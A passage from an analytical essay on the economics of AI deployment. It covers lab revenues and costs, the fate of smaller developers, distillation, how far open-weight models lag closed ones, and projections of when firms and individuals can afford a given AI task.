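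Most criminals seem to put convenience first. Check Point Research (2026) found that criminals were increasingly interested in self-hosted models, but reported on forums that these still performed worse than commercial ones. Transmit Security, an identity-security company, cites a CrowdStrike report in which users of criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Google's investigators found that some "private" criminal models were really commercial services behind a different interface.

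However, forum posts are a biased sample because, as Check Point notes, skilled actors leave far fewer traces there. The most capable covert users, who could do the most harm with private models, may therefore run them more often than the evidence suggests.

### What cheap deployment changes

When models become cheaper to run, more uses become worth paying for. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. A task that cost 6 cents at the start now costs a tenth of a cent, so uses valued anywhere between those amounts are now worth paying for.

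Cheap access also gives actors that can rent a model less reason to build one. A firm that spends $5 million a year on an API can save at most that amount by owning a model of equal quality. If the bill falls to $500,000, so does the largest possible saving. A company that sells access may have more reason to build, because lower prices can enlarge the market enough to cover the cost of a more expensive model.

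Lower running costs make stolen weights more valuable to a thief. At $280,000 a year for one copy of a model like K3, $3 million pays for about ten copies for a year. If the cost falls to a tenth, the same budget pays for about a hundred. But the thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one available lawfully, so a strong free model or cheap access to the original reduces the reward for theft. The incentive remains greatest for actors the developer refuses to serve and for states that want a capability their rivals have kept secret.

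Similarly, a developer that distills another developer's model can earn more from the skills it copies if the resulting model is cheap to serve. Amodei argues that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, a developer that sells access to its model also helps competitors catch up. It may then prefer to serve fewer customers or monitor them more closely, which would give honest customers another reason to want their own copies of the model.

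### Where the rule fails

The rule becomes circular when a state builds for security regardless of cost. An observer can always say afterwards that the state valued ownership more than the cost, but could not have used the rule to predict the state's decision. Comparing the cost with "the best model it could obtain" also assumes that a substitute exists. Amodei warns that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A state that fears such a model won't feel safe with the models its rival publishes.

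The rule also treats each actor's choice separately, although one release changes everyone else's. When Moonshot published K3, closed models of similar quality became less valuable. A developer that expects a competitor to release an equally good model soon may release its own first, while it can still attract attention, even if exclusivity would have been more profitable without that competitor.

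A government that wants AI for security can ignore the financial return, but its budget is still limited. If private partners fully match Korea's $3.48 billion, the total would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about nine weeks at its third-quarter rate. The comparison understates what Korea gets, because it would own chips that last for years. Still, a country can badly want a frontier model and be unable to keep up with the companies that build them.

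## Following revenue and insight into later models

An actor that deploys one model may be better placed to build or deploy the next. Cottier described the financial side of this as a feedback loop, in which a company deploys a model on a small but profitable scale and uses the revenue to deploy more. Growth can also come in jumps, when a product looks promising and investors suddenly put in a lot of money. His example was AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, which reportedly raised $64 million in July 2022 and almost doubled its total capital.

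Putting revenue and insight from one model into later models lets some actors reach deployments they couldn't afford at first. But the leading developers can do the same, and they start ahead. Cottier therefore expected them to keep and perhaps widen their lead, and expected little growth in the number of actors able to deploy the best models independently.

Sales of current models can fund later ones only if customers pay enough to cover both the cost of serving them and the cost of research. Revenue figures alone don't show whether they do.

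### Who pays the bills

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's revenue and operating losses since 2023. The two add up to the company's operating costs, and dividing revenue by those costs gives the share that customers paid. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* repeats press figures for OpenAI that allow the same calculation. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the table uses adjusted net losses, which leave out some accounting charges and so make both companies' finances look slightly better than they are.

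| Company | Period | Revenue | Approximate costs | Share paid by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $41 million | $592 million | 7% |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | $3.37 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $16.98 billion | 96% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.07 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
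| MiniMax | first half of 2025 | $30 million | $169 million | 18% |
| MiniMax | first half of 2026 | $117 million | $410 million | 28% |
| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | 191 million yuan | 1.94 billion yuan | 10% |
| Z.ai | first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | 2.92 billion yuan | 33% |

Anthropic's costs for 2025 include a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Without it, customers would have paid 41%.

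Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's income from deployed models grew enough to cover the compute used to develop later ones. Tom's Hardware calculates that after serving customers, paying resellers and marketing, the company kept 2 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, or about $23 million, and 66 cents a year later, or $10.7 billion. Training, research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion of compute in the first period and $5.93 billion in the second. Deployment therefore covered about 2% of this compute in early 2025 and all of it a year later, with nearly $5 billion left over. Salaries and other costs exceeded this remainder, leaving an operating loss of $693 million.

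Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. These figures cover all compute, including research, but no other costs. For each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about 90 cents of other costs, so it needed roughly $1.91 in revenue to break even.

Part of the gain didn't last. In the third quarter, revenue was about $17 billion on $9.9 billion of compute, or $1.71 per dollar of compute, just below that quarter's break-even point of $1.77. Demand had exceeded the capacity Anthropic bought in advance, and short-term compute cost more. Growth had also slowed, from about 140% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third, according to Hindustan Times.

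### Followers that still depend on investors

MiniMax (2026) reports revenue of $79.0 million for 2025. The company's costs in the first six months alone were more than twice that. Investors covered the difference and have since put in far more. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reports that the company raised HK$4.82 billion when it listed and HK$16.04 billion through a share sale and a bond issue in July 2026. The July sum is about $2 billion, or 17 times its revenue in the first half of 2026.

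Revenue covered a smaller share of Anthropic's costs in 2024 than of MiniMax's in early 2025. Anyone who judged the two companies by that share alone would have picked the wrong one. Two more informative measures are whether the share rises from one generation of models to the next and how much a company keeps from each sale.

Customers are covering a growing share of costs at both Chinese companies. 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) reports that MiniMax's chief executive put its annualised revenue above $800 million in August. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* gives Z.ai's annualised revenue as $1.6 billion at the end of that month, compared with $142 million earned in the first half of the year. Annualised revenue projects revenue from a recent period over a full year, so it overstates what has come in and assumes that customers will stay. J.P. Morgan's analysts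 expect Z.ai to make an adjusted profit by 2028, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

Z.ai's margins are less encouraging. The company used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, but it now earns 86.5% from its API and other cloud services. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) has fallen from 50% to 26.4%, and its gross profit of 252 million yuan covered only 12% of its research spending. Li Di, an AI entrepreneur interviewed by 北京商报, pointed out that an extra user costs the maker of a mobile app almost nothing but costs an AI service more.

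Anthropic faces the same costs but keeps 85 cents of each dollar after serving customers, against Z.ai's 26. The accounting may differ, but Anthropic can put far more of its revenue towards the next model. Z.ai is also short of chips and admits that its service suffers at busy times, so it can't simply make up for thin margins by adding customers.

### What became of the 2022 challengers

AI21 did not become the rising competitor that Cottier's example suggested. In May 2026 it laid off 110 of its 180 employees and stopped selling its models. The company called them "not a sufficient source of income on their own" (Globes, *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*). Its best-known founder, Amnon Shashua, left in July.

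AI21 started early, in 2017, with well-known scientists and an original product, the writing assistant Wordtune. Globes' *מפטרת ומשנה מסלול* attributes its decline to fierce competition, distance from Silicon Valley, frequent changes of direction and a refusal to raise the billions of dollars needed for its own chips. The article gives AI21's total funding as about $400 million, while אורבך (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*, gives $636 million. Both figures are less than 0.5% of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026.

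AI21's weak sales may have caused its shortage of capital as much as they resulted from it. But Anthropic's sales didn't pay for its early growth either. In 2023 its costs were 14 times its revenue, and it would have had to stop if investors had waited for customers to cover those costs.

Aleph Alpha, once Germany's answer to OpenAI, had more money. In late 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, although this included research and business commitments as well as shares. It still left the race to build ever-larger language models in September 2024 and turned to software that can run other companies' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

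Cohere, which agreed to take over Aleph Alpha, is still building models. The deal was awaiting regulatory approval in September 2026, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose*. Cohere's annualised revenue had reached only $240 million by the end of 2025, Inc. Russia reports, but the deal values the combined company at about $20 billion. The owner of the Lidl supermarkets is investing $600 million, and the German government plans to be a major customer. Cohere has found another way to keep going, because some customers and governments will pay extra for a supplier that isn't American or Chinese.

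These cases support Cottier's doubts about challengers more than his expectation that the same leaders would stay ahead. Anthropic earned almost nothing in 2023, but its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's had reached $50 billion by October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. So a newcomer can overtake a leader, but Anthropic needed a great deal of capital before its customers could support it.

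His prediction about the number of deployers has held for the best closed models, which only a few companies control, but not for slightly weaker models such as Kimi K3, which many hosting companies can run without having paid to build it.

### Capital and supplier finance

From 2023 to 2025, customers paid about 30% of Anthropic's $16.6 billion of operating costs, and investors paid most of the rest. According to prospectus figures that Zvi quotes, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion.

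Anthropic then returned to investors, selling 956 million shares at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026), which comes to $79.4 billion before fees. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) adds $26 billion of private placements with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. WGCU's total of more than $107 billion also includes about $2 billion of the founders' own shares, so the company itself raised about $105 billion, compared with total revenue of $38 billion from the start of 2023 to September 2026.

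The new capital mainly supports Anthropic's long-term commitments, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $900.9 billion, with another $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements with no fixed amount. Half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $106 billion a year, though the early payments will probably be smaller. Third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. If Anthropic's other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, it would need about $136 billion a year to break even, double that revenue. If those costs grew in proportion to compute, it would need $188 billion, nearly triple.

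Dario Amodei has warned that if a company buys chips for tenfold revenue growth in a year and revenue grows only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Using revenue to build later models can therefore work at today's scale and still fail because the company has bet on the next round being much larger.

Suppliers provide part of the money. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more under certain conditions. Lenders also finance separate companies that buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. Two of these deals came to $35 billion and $63 billion.

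Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier's investment can return to it as payment for chips. This inflates the supplier's sales more than Anthropic's. If Google invests a dollar and Anthropic spends it on Google's chips, Anthropic records a cost and no revenue. Anthropic's revenue would be circular only where suppliers buy Claude for their own use. They do buy some, but the 48% of revenue that came through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026 was largely from sales to other businesses.

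Anthropic's greater weakness is its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute, sell its models and offer competing ones. They can see its prices and could favour their own products. If one of them lost confidence, Anthropic could lose capital, chips and customers at the same time.

### What deployment teaches a developer

Deployment also produces knowledge, and some kinds favour large companies more than others.

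Usage data can help improve later models, and this effect is well documented. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and learned from customers' requests what people wanted from it. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described using such requests, along with examples and rankings by hired workers, to train a version called InstructGPT. The workers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large. The training used only tens of thousands of requests. A modest service can collect that many in a day, so a developer doesn't need a huge deployment to improve a model this way.

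Feedback on finished work may give a greater advantage to companies with many users. Cursor, which makes coding tools, reported in 2025 that it had retrained its autocomplete model using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Data like this goes out of date as the model changes, so a company needs users to keep supplying more.

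Engineering experience reduces the cost of serving a model. MiniMax credits more efficient infrastructure for the rise in its gross margin from 12.1% to 17.9%. Anthropic says that typical workloads cost about 25% less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, partly because of a lower price and partly because of greater efficiency, and that this did not reduce its margins. The same skills make later models cheaper to train, because reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference.

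A company also learns what customers will pay for, and sometimes that isn't another model. AI21 struggled to sell its language models, but sales of Maestro, its system for managing AI agents, rose from a few million dollars to between $30 million and $40 million in less than a year. AI21 concluded that it should focus on Maestro. גלעד (2026), in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, counts four changes of business focus at the company. Commercial insight can therefore lead a developer to stop trying to build transformative AI, even when it helps the business.

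### From deploying a model to building one

Cursor, by contrast, built its product around other companies' models, gained users and then trained its own models. It didn't have to pay for every stage of training, because its Composer 2 agent drew on one of Moonshot's open Kimi models.

This path is cheaper than Cottier's loop implies. A deployer can start with someone else's model, learn from its own customers and pay only for the later training that improves the model for their work. Ekonomim reports that Z.ai improved the coding and agent abilities of GLM-5.3 entirely through this later training, using the same base model. However, a company that adapts an open model still depends on someone else for the next base model, which makes it more a product developer than a rival to the leading labs.

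SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has since bought Cursor. A successful deployer that cannot afford to build a frontier model can thus contribute to a later one by selling itself, along with its users, data and staff, to a company that has the chips.

### A lab's own models in its research

Anthropic also uses its Claude models itself. According to Mint, they wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

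Research has not become 45 times faster. The extra code may be longer than necessary, or serve experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Research also involves choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results, which limits the gain from faster coding. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time, a model that does it instantly makes the project only 1.67 times as fast. Claude may speed up some of the other steps too, but the code figures don't measure that.

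A lab needs outside customers to collect usage data, but not to use its models in research on later ones. It can use a model this way before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and so deny the benefit to rivals that would otherwise rent or distil the model. Followers can use public models to speed up their own work, but only after release and within the owner's terms. The leader's advantage therefore grows with the gap between its internal and public models. Revenue still matters because it pays for the chips that run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

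### How the loop spreads models

The same loop that strengthens a leader also helps others follow it, because a company that sells a model's answers can't easily avoid selling training data as well. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including other labs that trained models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion in nine months, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken other rules, so the sum isn't an estimate of spending on distillation.

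People also carry knowledge from one company to another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Aidan Gomez worked at Google Brain before co-founding Cohere. A company's failure also spreads expertise, since the 110 people who lost their jobs at AI21 can take what they learned to other employers.

Investors have put money into MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish models that anyone can download. Cottier doubted that publishing weights had done much to speed up the development of more advanced models, because open models similar to GPT-3 arrived more than two years after it, when the leading developers had already moved on. He thought publishing weights mainly helped people find better ways to use the published model. His doubt is less justified now that developers behind the leaders publish much stronger models and companies such as Cursor build on them.

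Software built for customers can also make them less dependent on a leading developer. Maestro estimates the cost and chance of success of different combinations of models and tools, then looks for the best one. A business that uses such a system can replace an expensive model with a cheaper one wherever the results are good enough.

### How price competition could break it

A company that sells below cost can gain users quickly and look as if it has a working loop. One test is whether it could pay for its next model without new investment. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, enough for a little over two years at its first-half rate of loss, and it raised more in July. It is in no immediate danger, but it would be covering its losses with investors' money. Another test is whether the company can cut prices and keep its margin, as Anthropic says it did with Fable 5.1.

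If competition from open models forced Anthropic to cut prices by 30% and customers used Claude no more than before, revenue would fall from $16.3 billion to $11.4 billion, based on the first-half figures. Serving would still cost $2.4 billion, and reseller fees and marketing would cost $2.2 billion if they fell in line with revenue. The money left for research and everything else would drop from $10.7 billion to $6.8 billion. To make up the difference at the lower price, Anthropic would have to handle 58% more usage, which would require about 58% more chips unless it became more efficient.

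The same cut would reduce Z.ai's revenue to 668 million yuan, less than the 702 million it spent on providing its services, leaving nothing for research. A price war therefore hurts the followers first, unless their investors are more patient than the leader's. OpenAI has reduced the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts are possible. It says the cuts increased use, which would offset some of the lost revenue.

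An open model as good as a leader's best would threaten the leader more than one that is only cheap. At its first-half rate, Anthropic needed a little over three months of surplus to pay for six months of research compute, and more than six months to also cover salaries and its other remaining costs. If free models regularly matched its best ones sooner than that, customers would have little reason to keep paying the premium that finances the next model.

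## Projecting how the barriers will move

Whether free models catch up with a leader's best that quickly depends on how fast the cost of a given ability falls and how fast the best models improve. Better chips and training methods lower that cost every year, which lets more actors build or run a model with that ability. The leading labs use the same improvements to make stronger models, so the level that everyone else is trying to match keeps rising.

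### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express both changes with a few short formulas. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations *b* the money buys, and the training methods determine the performance *p* that those operations produce:

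*b* = *H*(*i*)

*p* = *A*(*b*)

Putting the first into the second gives performance as a function of money:

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

Here *H* is hardware price performance and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. As they improve, a developer needs less money to reach a given performance (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget reaches a higher performance (the performance effect).

The paper cites estimates that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better image-recognition methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of reaching a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Two examples from the paper roughly agree. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. In 2022 the company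 Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it would have cost in 2020, which is a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

The paper traces how a new ability, "Capability X", spreads from a large investor to a smaller company and finally to an individual. Suppose their training budgets are $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, and X costs $1 billion to train today. If the cost falls 3.6-fold a year, the company can afford X after 3.6 years and the individual after a little over seven. But by the time the company can afford X, the large investor's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start, so the investor is as far ahead as before.

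This assumes that budgets stay constant, but the leaders have raised theirs. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the large investor increases its spending at that rate and the company stays at $10 million, then a year from now the company will have a better model than it has today but will be 4.6 years from matching the leader's newest model, instead of 3.6. Pilz and colleagues expect that investors can keep up such growth only for a limited time.

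### What can narrow or preserve the lead

A leader gains little from further improvement once its performance on a task nears a ceiling. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so followers had only to reach the same level. The ceiling can also depend on what an application needs. An app that recognises twenty spoken commands doesn't benefit from a model that understands rare words. Many office tasks may have such ceilings, but they are harder to see in scientific research or military planning, where a better answer is nearly always worth having.

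Even once performance reaches a ceiling, a leader may keep its customers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching inconvenient. In direct contests, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a very small advantage can be enough to win, so a follower whose model is only slightly worse may get almost none of the benefit.

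The formulas also assume that everyone gets the improvements at the same time. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, and several large companies design their own chips. Followers therefore have to rediscover some improvements or wait for them to leak.

Released weights make the largest difference. The individual in the example waits only until someone releases a good enough model and running it becomes affordable, rather than waiting seven years to afford training one.

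### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

A study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson for Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (summarised in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

The researchers used five tests: two in mathematics, one in graduate-level science, one of chess puzzles and one of other game puzzles. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each point in time. They counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token, because a model with a low token price can still be expensive if it uses many tokens. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test, GPQA Diamond, after adjusting for guessing (81.25% of answers correct), at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months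 later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. This was an extreme case, as the average rate would give about a 47-fold fall in 18 months.

How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the subject and on how long ago models first reached that score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in the games. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

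The study has several limitations, some of which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists. Developers may train models for well-known tests, which would make scores improve faster than usefulness. Real customers don't switch to the cheapest model every week. The main data cover only three years, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the pre-2023 figures are extrapolated. The study also measures prices, which reflect profit margins and any losses investors cover, so the cost of computation may have fallen at a different rate.

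Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline than Epoch AI's study did. Using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, Zhu estimated that the market price of a given level of quality fell about 2.1-fold a year (0.73 log points). The difference is probably due in large part to Zhu's index measuring what a typical seller charges, while Epoch AI's study follows the cheapest one. Customers who keep searching for bargains may see prices fall at something like Epoch AI's rate, and those who stay with a familiar supplier may see them fall more slowly than Zhu estimated.

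Zhu also tested the effect of removing benchmarks that models might have seen in training. This hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the price index by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the whole trend. An index can therefore rank models reliably and still be a poor measure of how fast prices are falling. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 3.23-fold a year for a mathematics competition and others of up to 1,000-fold. The direction of the trend is certain, but a projection should use more than one rate.

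### How far open-weight models lag

Three recent measures put open-weight models between two and six months behind closed ones.

| Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score | 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, when their weights came out |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Average gap on a combined index of many benchmarks, converted into time | 4 months |
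| Mozilla, September 2026 | Gap in the length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between open-weight and closed models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high to when the weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

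Raschka's release-day figures show the lag at its shortest. It then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so by December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Small differences in score can also change the lag, because the closed frontier rises in steps. If an open model scores one point above a closed model instead of level with it, his method compares it with the next closed model, which may have come out weeks later. On Epoch AI's index, the leading model has typically kept its place for about seven weeks since early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

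Averaging over many months avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the average gap since January 2026 as 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. But a single average for all abilities can hide a longer lag in one field. In hacking and cyber defence, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for the best open model in October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The top of that range comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where the institute had fewer tests.

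Mozilla's measure relies on data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and found that closed models' time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 doublings, and 0.8 × 5.5 gives the 4.4-month gap.

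Mozilla's own growth rates are a reason not to project this figure far ahead. Mozilla estimates that open models double their time horizon every 3.9 months, which would let them overtake closed models in about eleven months, but Epoch AI finds the gap widening slightly. The trend has also reversed before. Closed models led by 8 points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025, and by 3.3 points in Mozilla's first edition, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate of the gap is close to Epoch AI's.

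Any fixed set of benchmarks can mislead over a long period. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once most models score near the top of a test, the measured gap between open and closed models shrinks, even if the newest closed models can now do work that the test doesn't cover.

The most serious problem is that all three measures count from the day a closed model becomes public. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1, the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, internally for three months before releasing it, the open model would have been about 155 days behind Anthropic instead of 64. Moonshot and other open developers also have unreleased models, so the gap between laboratories doesn't have to be longer than the public one. But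 a lab that is ahead can hold a model back, while a follower that wants attention has good reason to publish quickly. The public lag is the right measure for customers, but it is probably too short for a government that wants to know how long one company could be the only one with a dangerous ability.

The measures also compare hosted models, so the lag is longer for people who run their own. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, on Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 below. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* is a better guide for an individual with a gaming computer, and puts the lag of models that run on a consumer GPU at a year or less.

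### The best ability is a different product

The barriers to building and running a model of fixed ability are both falling. At Pilz and colleagues' rate, a model that costs $50 million to train today would cost about $14 million to reproduce a year from now. At Epoch AI's rate, a job that costs $1,000 to run today would cost $77 by then, so running may be getting cheaper faster than building. At the frontier, however, the barrier to building is rising, because training costs there have been rising 3.5-fold a year. The question is whether running a frontier model is getting more expensive too.

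In the seven years to December 2025, the models in METR's tests grew 4,000-fold in parameters and came to use about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency also improved enormously, so this growth alone doesn't show whether costs rose. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord therefore calculated an "hourly" cost, which is the cost of running the model on a task divided by the time the task takes a person.

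He read the costs off a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew as it used more tokens. Each model had a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost was lowest. That cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Beyond the sweet spot, the hourly cost rose. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

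Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The evidence for a trend over time is weaker than that, because he had only a few models and did not plot cost against release date. He also suspected that the chart overstated the costs of OpenAI's models several-fold, and all the models are now old. His finding that the last part of a model's ability costs far more than the rest is more solid.

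Zhu's data also support this. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price of a token fell. This is compatible with Epoch AI's trend, since customers can spend the savings on models that reason for longer. Customers who do this pay the same amount for better work, which is the performance effect applied to running a model.

Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading labs less than they seem to, because the labs' own models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of ability. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, supports this. A customer who wants last year's ability at a low price can often buy it from the lab that had it first. But the lab then earns much less for that ability, so it still needs a new one to sell at a high price.

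### Supply of and demand for inference

A low price per task is little help to someone who needs a million agents but can't get the chips to run them. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported an estimate by Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a later and higher estimate of supply growth. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, although the chips' raw speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The new estimate includes memory and the links between chips, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes as part of its new Inference Performance Index. This is a better measure for large models because the chips running them are often idle until data arrives. Even if capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, demand would more than double each year relative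 to it.

Businesses seem to be adapting by moving ordinary work to cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reports, using data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, that the average price American firms paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. Frontier models' share of their usage fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. A small model needs far less computing capacity per token than a frontier model, so tenfold growth in tokens needn't require tenfold growth in chips. The shortage is likely to be worst for the newest and largest models, but it affects cheap ones too. DeepSeek's price increase in August was the first list-price rise Mozilla recorded for an open model.

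If computing costs fell as fast as the prices Epoch AI tracks, a year from now the million-agent deployment priced earlier at $25 billion annually would cost $1.9 billion annually for the same work. In a shortage, suppliers could keep part of that saving as profit.

### Dates for three buyers

Suppose that in December 2026 a job such as a thorough security review of a company's software costs $1,000 on the best public model. A large firm can spend $10 million a year on 10,000 such jobs, or $1,000 each. A small firm can spend $10,000 a year on 100 jobs, or $100 each, and an individual can spend $120 a year on 12 jobs, or $10 each. These budgets are invented.

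If the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, then

years to wait = log(price today ÷ price the buyer can pay) ÷ log(*r*).

The price has to fall tenfold for the small firm. If it falls 13-fold a year, that takes log(10) ÷ log(13) = 0.90 years, or 10.8 months. For the individual, the price has to fall a hundredfold, which takes twice as long.

Halving the trend means the price takes twice as long to fall by any given factor, so the yearly factor is the square root of 13, or 3.6. The table also includes Zhu's rate and a version of Epoch AI's trend that begins at 75-fold a year and slows steadily over two years to 4.7-fold a year, as the study found for newly reached scores.

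| How fast the price falls | Large firm ($1,000) | Small firm ($100) | Individual ($10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start, then slowing | December 2026 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| 13-fold a year | December 2026 | October 2027 | September 2028 |
| Half that trend, 3.6-fold a year | December 2026 | September 2028 | July 2030 |
| Zhu's rate, 2.1-fold a year | December 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |

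Halving the trend delays the small firm by eleven months and the individual by almost two years. If halving meant a factor of 6.5 a year, the total waits would be about 15 and 30 months. The slower the trend, the more the dates depend on how much the buyer can pay.

The dates in the table apply to buyers who will use any model, open or closed. A buyer who insists on open weights must also wait for an open model that can do the job. With a four-month lag, one would appear in April 2027. That would delay the large firm, which could otherwise start now, but not the other two, which can't afford the job until later. If the lag in cybersecurity is seven months, the large firm would wait until July, and the small firm would barely be delayed even in the fastest case.

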